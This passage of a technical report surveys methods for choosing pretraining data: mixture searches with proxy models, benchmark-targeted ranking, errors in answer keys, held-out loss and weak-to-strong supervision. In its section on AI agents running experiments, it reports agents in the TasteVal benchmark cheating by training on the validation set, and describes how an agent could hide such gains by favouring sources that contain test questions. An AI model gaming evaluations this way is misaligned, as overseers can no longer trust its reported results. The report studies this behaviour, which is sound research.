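| Code from GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Full-text medical papers | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| Scientific preprints | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Most of the technical sources nearly disappeared from the mixture. Excess loss is the same subtraction that Mindermann and colleagues used for single examples, and it may share the weakness of giving research papers a low weight if the small reference model can't learn to predict them.

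Xie and colleagues suggest a more benign explanation, that a model may need few examples from very predictable and very unpredictable sources, while extra text from sources in between improves its predictions on all of them. In support, the 8-billion-parameter model predicted every source better with the new weights, including the preprints, whose weight had fallen by a factor of 29. But none of the five tests covered mathematics or code, and a model can predict a paper better overall by improving only on the English around the equations. The weights also depended on the proxy. A 1-billion-parameter proxy gave most of the extra weight to a different collection of web pages.

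### Fitting a curve to small training runs

Another approach is to train many small models on different mixtures and fit a function that predicts the score from the weights. Suppose there are two sources, web pages and research papers, and w is the share of web pages. Three proxy models have these losses on the target text:

| Share of web pages, w | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 |

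The quadratic through these points is

L(w) = 3.6 − 2.0w + 1.6w²

Its slope, −2.0 + 3.2w, is zero at w = 0.625, where the predicted loss is 2.975. The curators would therefore train the large model on 62.5 per cent web pages, a mixture that none of the proxies used.

This curve is quite flat near its minimum. Any share between 50 and 75 per cent gives a predicted loss within 0.025 of the lowest value, so a small error in the weights does little harm, but the best few mixtures are hard to tell apart.

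In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) searched for the best mixture of 17 sources from the Pile. They trained 512 small proxy models of 1 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens of a different random mixture, and recorded each model's loss on the Pile's web pages. They then fitted a predictor of many decision trees to estimate this loss from the mixture. The predictor could score a million new mixtures in under ten seconds of processor time, and they averaged the 100 mixtures with the best scores.

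A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture averaged 47.3 per cent on 14 tests, compared with 45.1 for the Pile's hand-chosen weights. DoReMi's published weights, adapted to the 17 sources, gave 46.8 and had taken about ten times as much compute to find. But training on the web pages alone, with no search, also gave 46.8, so using more web text was enough to get most of the gain over the hand-chosen weights.

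### Sources that help only in combination

The quadratic in the example can also be written as

L(w) = 3.2w + 3.6(1 − w) − 1.6w(1 − w)

The first two terms average the losses from training on each source alone. The last term is the interaction, the extra improvement from combining the sources. Statisticians have long used this form for recipes and chemical blends. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) applied it to RegMix's 512 training runs. With 17 sources, the formula has 17 individual terms and 136 interactions. The fitting method set the weakest terms to zero, leaving 80.

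A collection of corporate emails from Enron had the best individual term, while preprints, medical papers, court documents and code all had poor individual terms. But the four strongest interactions in the model each paired one of these four sources with web pages. A curator who rated each source separately might therefore keep the emails and drop the papers. However, these terms describe loss on web pages, so they don't show which sources help a model with mathematics or medicine.

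Mao and Du also found a more efficient way to choose the proxies' mixtures. Their design mostly uses single sources and half-and-half pairs, like the three runs in the example. In simulations, it needed about 25 per cent fewer proxies than RegMix's random design to rank mixtures equally well. The simulated losses came from Mao and Du's own fitted formula, so real savings could be smaller.

### Searching in rounds and allowing for scale

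Web text doesn't come with useful source labels. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) creates them automatically by using an embedding model to group similar documents into about 1,000 clusters. It then uses classifiers to remove the low-quality clusters and merges the rest into about 20.

CLIMB then searches for the best mixture of these clusters in rounds. It trains proxies on a few random mixtures, fits a predictor to their scores, and picks the next mixtures from those with the best predicted scores, so later rounds focus on promising mixtures instead of covering the whole range. Diao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model further on 400 billion tokens of their final mixture, and it scored 2.0 per cent higher than Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

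Mixture scaling laws add the size of the training run to the formula. In the usual setup, described in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), a function fᵢ(N, D, h) predicts the loss on source i for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens with weights h. Curators fit these functions to small runs, then choose the weights that minimise

Σ wᵢ fᵢ(N, D, h)

where wᵢ is how much they care about source i. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts the loss on a separate target text in a similar way.

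A formula that includes size can give a different mixture for the large run, which matters when a source is scarce. Suppose German has a weight of 10 per cent but only 1 billion tokens are available. Training a proxy on 10 billion tokens uses each German text once, while training a model on a trillion tokens uses it 100 times. A short proxy run would probably overstate the value of that weight. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) accounts for the amount of target text available, and finds that a formula which treats all tokens as interchangeable fails completely.

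The simplest laws may not fit most sources. They predict a straight line when a source's loss is plotted against its weight on logarithmic axes. When Liu and colleagues plotted each source this way, mathematics problems came close to a straight line, but most sources did not.

### Current methods

Poolside encountered the scarcity problem when it trained Laguna M.1, a coding model, on a hand-designed mixture that repeated its small, high-value datasets too often. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes AutoMixer, the automated search that Poolside built for its next model, XS.2. Each search trains about 60 proxy models of roughly 0.5 billion parameters, each on about 60 billion tokens. The mixtures cover more than 50 groups of data, and all stay close to a hand-made starting mixture, x₀.

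AutoMixer fits a separate function fⱼ for each of five abilities, such as coding and mathematical reasoning. It then looks for the mixture x that maximises

Σ wⱼ fⱼ(x) − λ KL(x ‖ x₀)

The second term is a penalty that grows as the mixture moves away from x₀. A limit of this kind is necessary because 60 training runs can't determine all 1,275 terms of a full quadratic in 50 sources. Poolside's judgment about its sources therefore still influences the result through x₀.

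In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the new mixture raised scores relative to the hand-made mixture by 43 per cent on one coding test, 41 per cent on school mathematics and 39 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a coding test that the search hadn't used. Scores on four commonsense and science tests fell by up to 6.8 per cent. The final mixture for XS.2 included 30.6 per cent raw code, 25.4 per cent synthetic and code-related text, 25.2 per cent web pages, 9.0 per cent mathematics and 1.1 per cent academic papers.

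Other recent methods try to get more information from each proxy. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the proxies' whole loss curves to predict which mixture will help most at each stage of training. With five changes of mixture during a run, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 48.44 per cent on 13 tests, compared with 47.41 for RegMix's fixed mixture. With 128 proxies instead of 512, the model still averaged 48.15. Like RegMix, the method chose mixtures only to lower the loss on web pages.

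*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single proxy and adjusts the sources' weights by gradient descent as the proxy learns. A source gains weight if its gradient points in the same direction as the target's. This applies gradient similarity to sources instead of texts. The search took 1.3 processor-hours, about 550 times fewer than RegMix.

It is also possible to test a mixture without training a model on it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, start from one base model and train a separate copy for each source, using half general text and half text from that source. They then average the copies' parameters:

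θ = Σ αᵢθᵢ

A weighted average of the parameters of several model copies, each trained on one source, approximates a model trained on a mixture with the same weights αᵢ. This works as long as training on each source moves the parameters only a little from their common starting point. Once the copies are trained, trying another mixture requires only averaging them with new weights and testing the result.

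To check the method, Li and colleagues trained 96 models on real random mixtures. With seven copies, which took about 210 billion training tokens in total, the merged models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real ones. Ordinary proxies needed 1,344 billion tokens to reach 0.82. The best mixture found using the merged models would have ranked 12th among the 96 in code and 14th in mathematics, but only 46th in general language tests. General scores varied little between mixtures, so the low rank there reflects a smaller difference in score than it might suggest.

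### Whether small models rank mixtures correctly

Most of these methods assume that the best mixture for a small model is also the best, or nearly the best, for a large one. RegMix's results support this. It trained a predictor on the results of models with 1 million parameters, and the predictor's ranking of 64 new mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of models 1,000 times larger. In *Domain2Vec* (2025), mixtures of two sources ranked nearly the same at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, although the best mixture varied a lot with the validation text.

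*Olmix* (2026) reports weaker results for very small models. Proxies of 1 million parameters had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures, compared with about 0.9 for proxies of 30 million parameters, the size the project chose. RegMix may have done better with tiny models because its predictor combined 512 runs, which averages out much of the noise, and because it had to predict loss on only one kind of text.

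How developers train the proxies also matters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared small and large models' rankings of datasets, drawing on more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, which set how far the parameters move at each step, the correlations between the rankings were below 0.75. With much smaller learning rates, they rose above 0.92. A developer could easily mistake an error caused by a proxy's training settings for one caused by its size.

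A high correlation can hide a serious mistake about one dataset. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared eight datasets at four model sizes. Six established ones kept much the same order, but MixtureVitae rose from last place at 0.13 billion parameters to fourth at 1.7 billion. Curators who relied on the smallest models would have discarded it. However, leaving out one of the 11 tests drops it from fourth to seventh.

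### Mathematics, code and text that is too advanced for the proxy

Small models do no better than chance on many mathematics and programming tests. All mixtures get about the same score on these tests, so the fitted curve is flat. RegMix's figure of 0.97 is for loss on web pages, so it isn't evidence about these tests.

Developers can instead measure the proxy's loss on a correct answer. A model that can't solve a problem may still give the right solution a higher probability after training on better data. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the ratio between how much test scores differ across models and how much they fluctuate during training. Using the loss on correct answers raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. It also made small models' results a better guide to which dataset was better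 on 90 per cent of the benchmarks. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) develops another substitute score, which lets developers use proxies of under 100 million parameters to rank datasets by how well a 1.2-billion-parameter model would reason after training on them.

Li and colleagues found a different problem when they tested ordinary proxies, which were the same size as the final model but trained on much less data.

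| Tokens per proxy | Mathematics: all mixtures | Mathematics: best quarter | Code: all mixtures | Code: best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.85 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 12 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The figures are rank correlations with models trained on 50 billion tokens. Short runs separated mixtures that were good for mathematics from bad ones, but couldn't rank the good ones. Curators most need the ranking of the best mixtures, though the correlations within the best quarter are rough because it contains only 24 mixtures.

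None of these experiments tested research-level text. As with influence, someone would have to supply correct answers, and the proxy would also need to be capable of learning something relevant from the text. After training on algebra papers, a small model might predict a correct proof better because it has learned the notation, while a larger one might also learn the argument. The small model's result would then understate how useful the papers are. So curators can find a valuable source without understanding it, but they need a proxy capable enough to learn from it. This may be one reason to spend the compute on proxies as large as Poolside's.

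### What the source boundaries hide

A mixture search can't separate good text from bad within a source. Suppose a forum is 1 per cent original proofs and 99 per cent chatter, and has a weight of 20 per cent in the mixture. Proofs from the forum then make up 0.2 per cent of the training data. Doubling the forum's weight adds 0.2 percentage points of proofs but also 19.8 percentage points of chatter, so the search will probably reject the change even if the proofs are excellent.

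Dividing the data into finer sources would help, and software can do this. Liu and colleagues tried 100 sources, each a single website, and trained 1,000 tiny proxy models. The resulting predictor's rankings of mixtures had a correlation of 0.99 with the rankings from models of 60 million parameters. CLIMB clusters documents by meaning, which separates algebra from cookery but is likely to put a correct proof and a flawed one on the same subject in the same cluster.

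More sources also make the search harder. When Li and colleagues went from 7 groups to 15, their method still ranked mixtures well but needed about twice as many training tokens, because each group requires its own model. They warn that many groups in a fine division have tiny weights, and that changing such a weight barely affects a proxy's score. A small collection of exceptional text is therefore hard to evaluate both within a large source, where its effect is averaged with everything else, and as a source of its own, where its effect may be too small to measure.

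### AI agents that run the search

Curators usually decide where to draw the boundaries between sources and which experiments to run, but AI agents have begun to do this too. Poolside uses agents to design and run experiments and analyse the results. In *AutoData* (2026), agents write data-selection methods as programs, run them and revise them based on the results. Besides adjusting the weights of sources, such an agent can write a new filter or divide a source in two.

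*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include curating pretraining data. The tested model describes each experiment, and a coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out and reports the results. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt has 40 hours on one high-end processor. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and their best attempt set the standard.

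The best expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, to reach the same score (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model cost about one thirtieth as much as an expert. Models' compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of compute, have improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months.

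Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, and they report combined results, so Opus 5.5's lead might be larger or smaller on data curation. They also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. Searching for a mixture with small proxies fits that description well, but checking whether the mixture still works in a full-size model takes much longer.

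An agent can also raise its score by cheating. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on the validation set, which accounted for a third of the invalid submissions. The auditing model found no cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models. An agent searching for training data could get the same benefit less visibly by favouring a source that happens to contain the validation questions.

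## The tests and losses that selection aims at

With influence scores and mixture searches, curators don't have to grade documents, but someone still has to choose the target. A mistake in the target does far more harm than misjudging one page, because it changes the score of every page in the pool. Most curators use either benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key, or loss on held-out text, which needs no key.

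### Ranking documents by a benchmark

Curators who never set a target usually have one anyway. DCLM's developers, for instance, tried several reference sets and kept the one whose selection scored best on benchmarks. At Apple, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, made the target explicit with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR):

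1. The curators run the benchmarks' training questions, and a sample of 10 million web documents, through an embedding model.
2. Each of more than 14,000 questions ranks the sampled documents by similarity, and each document keeps the best rank it gets from any question.
3. A fastText classifier learns to tell the top 10 per cent of these documents from the rest.
4. The classifier scores the whole pool, and the curators keep the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens.

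Keeping the best rank favours a document that closely matches one question over one that loosely matches many. Rewarding average similarity instead lowered accuracy from 62.2 to 58.2 per cent. A classifier trained to tell benchmark questions from web pages also did worse, at 59.7 per cent. It could separate the two almost perfectly, so its training probably did little to teach it finer distinctions.

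The team trained over 500 models to compare selections on ten standard benchmarks. BETR matched the accuracy of DCLM's filter with 55 per cent of the compute on one web pool and about 40 per cent on another. To match unfiltered text, it needed about a fifth of the compute. Leaked test questions explain little of this advantage, because removing web pages that overlapped with the tests lowered scores by only 0.2 points.

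The best share of the pool to keep depended on the size of the training run. The top 3 per cent worked best at 10²⁰ operations, and the team estimates that 30 per cent would be best at 10²³. Reflection also relaxed its filter as its models grew.

### Skills outside the target

BETR can also select data for a single benchmark. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models with 7 billion parameters. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, and TriviaQA tests recall of facts. Guessing on MMLU gives an accuracy of 25%.

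| Target | PIQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | Average of all ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 82.6 | 17.3 | 27.0 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.1 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 58.7 |
| MMLU | 74.1 | 25.3 | 53.0 | 56.9 |
| All ten | 81.3 | 40.4 | 48.9 | 62.3 |

A model trained on unfiltered text averaged 56.0, so aiming at PIQA alone was worse than not selecting at all.

Selecting data for all ten benchmarks avoids most of these losses, but only on those ten. Mizrahi and colleagues did larger training runs, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and tested the resulting models on 39 other benchmarks as well.

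| Selection | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The selection that scored highest on the ten tests also scored lowest on the others. It beat DCLM's filter by 1.7 points on the ten but trailed it by 2.1 points on the others, a loss that a curator who checked only the ten would have missed. When BETR targeted the 39 tests, it barely beat DCLM's filter even on those, so direct targeting seems to help most when the target is fairly narrow.

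Sampling noise can also hide small improvements on a benchmark, even when a model is large enough to score above chance. If a model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, which is as large as many of the gains in this field. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

### Wrong answers in the key

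Suppose a test has 100 questions and its key is wrong on ten of them. A model trained on dataset A truly answers 88 questions correctly, and a model trained on dataset B answers 95. On a question with a wrong key, a model earns the mark only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its score is therefore

score = true correct answers − correct answers marked wrong + wrong answers marked right

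If each model is as accurate on the miskeyed questions as on the sound ones, B still scores higher on average. A averages 79.2 marks on the 90 sound questions, and B averages 85.5. Matching wrong keys can add at most 1.2 marks to A's average and 0.5 to B's.

The ranking can reverse if dataset A teaches some of the answer key's mistakes. In the following cases, the model trained on dataset B answers all ten miskeyed questions correctly and so loses ten marks.

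| Key's mistakes that A repeats | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 78 | 85 |
| 3 of 10 | 84 | 85 |
| 4 of 10 | 86 | 85 |
| 10 of 10 | 98 | 85 |

Dataset A overtakes dataset B when errors in the answer key raise its score relative to B's by more than seven marks, which is B's true lead. Four mistakes shared by A and the key are enough. This could easily happen if the people who wrote the key had learned from the same outdated textbook that A contains. Curators would then discard B because it teaches the right answers. As with the poor selectors in Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, shared mistakes do more damage than unrelated ones.

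A perfect model would score 90 on this test. Any score above that is a sign that a model has learned the key's errors.

Wrong keys do even more damage when curators select data to lower the loss on the keyed answers. Suppose a good model assigns 95 per cent probability to the keyed answer on each of the 90 sound questions and 1 per cent on each of the ten miskeyed ones. Each sound question contributes a loss of 0.05 and each miskeyed one a loss of 4.6, so the ten wrong keys account for about nine tenths of the total. Selecting data to lower this loss will therefore favour text that teaches the wrong answers, and this effect grows as the model improves.

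Error rates of this size occur in expert-level tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for leading models. Later that year, the research company FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions against published literature and concluded that about 29 per cent of the answers were wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The listed answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which laboratories have made only a few atoms. Metacelsus, in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a forum comment, cites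 it as a trick question rather than a deep one.

FutureHouse suspects that the exam's incentives were at fault, and arithmetic supports this. Suppose 5 per cent of submitted questions have a wrong key, leading models can answer 80 per cent of the sound ones, and the organisers reject every question on which a model agrees with the key. Of each 100 submissions, that leaves 19 sound questions and nearly all five miskeyed ones, so the error rate rises from 5 to about 21 per cent. Selecting questions that models get wrong therefore also selects questions with wrong keys.

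*HLE-Verified* (2026) is a later correction covering the whole exam. Its reviewers confirmed only 668 of the original 2,500 questions as they stood. Pairs of experts independently repaired flawed questions, and a final review certified 1,143 of them. The remaining 689 were neither confirmed nor certified. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam. The flaws included ambiguous wording and faulty explanations as well as wrong answers, so the gains didn't necessarily all come from questions where the models had been right and the answer key wrong.

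The project also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or the answer key. Curators can therefore look for mistakes by sending an expert the questions on which a strong model confidently disagrees with the key. The physics specialists in TheoPhysEval found their own errors in much the same way.

### Loss on held-out text

Measuring held-out loss doesn't require experts to write an answer key, because the right answer to each prediction is the next token in the text. Curators could hold out a thousand papers in a field none of them understands and select the data that best helps a model predict those papers. The held-out text has to stay fixed, because curators could lower the loss on the selected data just by selecting easier text.

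Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large amount of text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's held-out code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This is striking because the loss was measured on code, so nobody had to select mathematical questions to see the improvement.

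Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, say this loss began falling faster in February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that it has since fallen four to ten times faster than before, depending on how Cotra and Denain fit the trend. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers the fairly ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once.

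The figures suggest that loss tracks something valuable, at least across large differences between models. They don't show how well loss works for choosing data, because the 13 models in OpenAI's series differ in size, design and computing power as well as in data.

Loss has a more basic problem as a guide to choosing excellent text, because it gives every token equal weight, whether the writing is mediocre or excellent. Suppose 98 per cent of the held-out tokens come from ordinary pages and 2 per cent from outstanding ones. Lowering the loss on the ordinary pages by 0.01 improves the average as much as lowering it on the outstanding pages by 0.49. A selection that teaches a model the conventions of routine prose could therefore score better than one that teaches it to follow a difficult argument.

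Curators can restrict the held-out set to outstanding text, but then they have to recognise which text is outstanding. Even then, the loss measures how well a model predicts what the author wrote, whether or not it is true. If a held-out paper contains a mistaken proof, a model gets a lower loss by predicting the mistake.

### Lower loss without better answers

Nait Saada and colleagues found that quality classifiers can raise benchmark accuracy while worsening loss on the classifiers' reference set. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why higher accuracy doesn't always come with lower loss. Loss also depends on confidence, so a more confident model must be sufficiently more accurate to have a lower loss.

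Take two models answering yes-or-no questions. The first is right 80 per cent of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80 per cent. Its loss is

−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ 0.50

The second is right 90 per cent of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9 per cent. Its loss is

−0.9 log 0.999 − 0.1 log 0.001 ≈ 0.69

Selecting by loss would pick the less accurate model. That may be better if people rely on the model's confidence, but it is the wrong choice if they use only its answers.

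Training after pretraining widens the gap between pretraining loss and capability scores. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Conversely, Techkoll reports that METR found no break in two capability indices to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use longer answers, a skill that the indices measure and the loss does not.

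Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 open reasoning models released over 18 months. Among models whose base versions had the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress happened without any fall in loss. Most of that half probably comes from later training rather than from pretraining data, which makes it less worrying for a curator. But if some pretraining data made a model easier to improve later, the model's loss might not reflect that.

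The choice of held-out text may also distort the results. OpenAI measured loss on code, and critics objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower this loss without making them better at everything else. Ivanov measured loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and got nearly the same overall result with each. Losses on individual datasets agreed less consistently. So the choice may matter little when comparing whole models, but more when a curator compares two similar datasets.

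### Selecting too hard on an imperfect score

Every target measures usefulness with some error, and selection favours texts whose errors happen to be large and positive. In the simplest case, a text's score is M = V + E. Here V is its true value, E is the error, and the two are independent and follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean zero. For texts with score m, the expected true value is

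E[V | M = m] = r²m, where r² = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_E²)

σ_V and σ_E are the standard deviations of value and error, and r is the correlation between score and value. The remaining (1 − r²)m is error.

Suppose value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, so r² is one half. The last column of the table also assumes that one page in a thousand has an ordinary value but gets ten extra points by mistake, perhaps because it contains leaked test questions.

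| Share of texts kept | Average score | Average true value | Average error | Average true value with the faulty pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 2.38 | about 0 |

In the purely Gaussian case, stricter selection always finds better text. The gap between the score and the true value grows, but error stays at half of the score. Stricter selection can fail when the pool includes the faulty pages. They hardly matter in the top tenth of the pool, where they make up 1 per cent of the text, but they make up nearly all of the top thousandth.

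Whether strict selection works therefore depends on how often the score is very wrong, which its average accuracy doesn't measure. This is another reason to trust filters more for removing bad data than for finding a tiny excellent subset.

Curators can also select better-than-average text using a score that is mostly noise, as long as its errors are unrelated to value and rarely extreme. In the Gaussian case, if errors have nine times the variance of true value, the top 1 per cent of texts by score still have an average value 0.84 standard deviations above the mean.

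Benchmark scores don't meet the first of those conditions, because a text that teaches the format or common topics of ten tests gets credit on all ten, and averaging them doesn't cancel the error. Mizrahi and colleagues interpret their result on the 39 other benchmarks as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Curators can estimate the damage with a second test that they didn't use for selection. If they start selecting data by that test too, they need a third one to make the estimate.

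### What goes into the target

Replacing the ten-benchmark target with TriviaQA alone raised TriviaQA accuracy by 8.4 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 6.7 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the curators value recalling facts compared with answering exam questions. Averaging ten benchmarks also involves a value choice, because it counts a point on each equally. Poolside made the same kind of choice when it set weights for five abilities in its mixture search.

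Selection aimed at a set of tests gives no weight to a skill that none of them covers. Text that teaches the skill enters the training data only by chance or because it resembles something on a test. When Mizrahi and colleagues aimed their selection at code from GitHub instead of at benchmarks, average accuracy on the ten tests fell to 52.3 per cent, below the 56.0 per cent for unfiltered text. None of the ten tests measures programming, so the average did not reflect any gain in programming skill.

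The ten benchmarks also don't test for virtues such as admitting ignorance, changing one's mind for a good reason or explaining an idea patiently. Their scoring can even favor guessing over admitting ignorance. On a question with four options, a guess scores a quarter of a mark on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so data that teaches a model to guess will look better than data that teaches it to admit ignorance. Developers try to teach honesty later, in the reinforcement learning stage that Kaplan describes, but they have already chosen the pretraining data without considering honesty.

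Selecting data for more target benchmarks can improve accuracy on other tests too. When Mizrahi and colleagues increased the number of target benchmarks from one to five, accuracy on the ten tests outside the target hardly changed, but it rose steadily as they added more, up to all 39. However, they could add only existing benchmarks, and people mostly build benchmarks for skills that are easy to mark.

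## Learning from weak labels, easy problems and comparisons of flawed answers

Curators who can't reliably mark a set of problems can still make other judgments. They can have a weak teacher, such as a non-expert or a small model, label the problems, and some of the labels will be right. They can mark easier problems on the same subject. They may also be able to tell which of two poor answers is better, even if they couldn't write a good one. Developers mostly use such judgments to fine-tune models after pretraining.

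### Students that surpass their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment while working at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model to stand in for the people:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, then fine-tune a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
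3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60 and recover none of it.

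The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always beat their teachers, but the margin varied by task. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10 per cent. The last result is discouraging because preference judgments are what developers most need for training chatbots.

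The results on the language datasets improved when the team rewarded the student for disagreeing with its teacher confidently. Their method replaces each label with a blend:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own current answer

With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80.

Burns and colleagues think this works because the student has mostly learned the subject in pretraining, so the labels only have to show which of its many abilities the developers want. They warn that their experiments may make this look too easy, since the pretraining text already contained examples of people doing these tasks well. One of their image experiments avoids that problem by using a newer model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6 per cent accuracy, labelled photographs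 for this student, which reached 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this explanation for small networks. In their model, a task depends on one direction in a space of d dimensions. Pretraining has already narrowed the student's search to a space of s dimensions, and the teacher has roughly learned the direction. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student then needs about s^(3/2) examples to find the direction. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 examples, while a learner without the head start would need at least 10,000. Under the theorem's conditions, the student also keeps its other skills, which in this theory make it the better model. But its guaranteed error on the direction can't fall below the teacher's, so it doesn't correct its teacher on the task itself.

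If that is right, weak labels are good for bringing out skills a model learned in pretraining but poor for teaching new ones.

### Predicting when the teacher is right

Curators could improve on raw weak labels if they knew which ones to trust. One obvious method is to keep only the labels the teacher is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5 to 20 per cent and found that this helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60 per cent accurate, and stopped helping at 70 to 80 per cent.

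Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look inside the teacher instead. A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering, can contain evidence that an answer is wrong even when the model gives it high probability. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The teacher answers questions from a related dataset that has correct answers.
2. A small network, the trust function, takes the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of each answer and learns to predict whether the answer is right.
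3. The teacher answers the target questions, for which the curators have no correct answers, and the trust function gives each answer a score from 0 to 1.
4. The student trains on the highest-scoring answers.

The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracies. Within each row, the last three columns use the same number of training examples.

| Task, teacher → student | Teacher | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
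|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge, OLMo 2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B → 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH-500, Gemma 3 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
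| Chess puzzles, OLMo 2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

On general knowledge, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters that gets about half the questions right can train a 14-billion-parameter student as well as the true labels can. But the filter could add little here, because weak labels chosen at random already bring the student to 86.0 per cent accuracy. By the measure Burns and colleagues use, those labels recover 97 per cent of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on true labels, and the student recovers 78 per cent before any fine-tuning.

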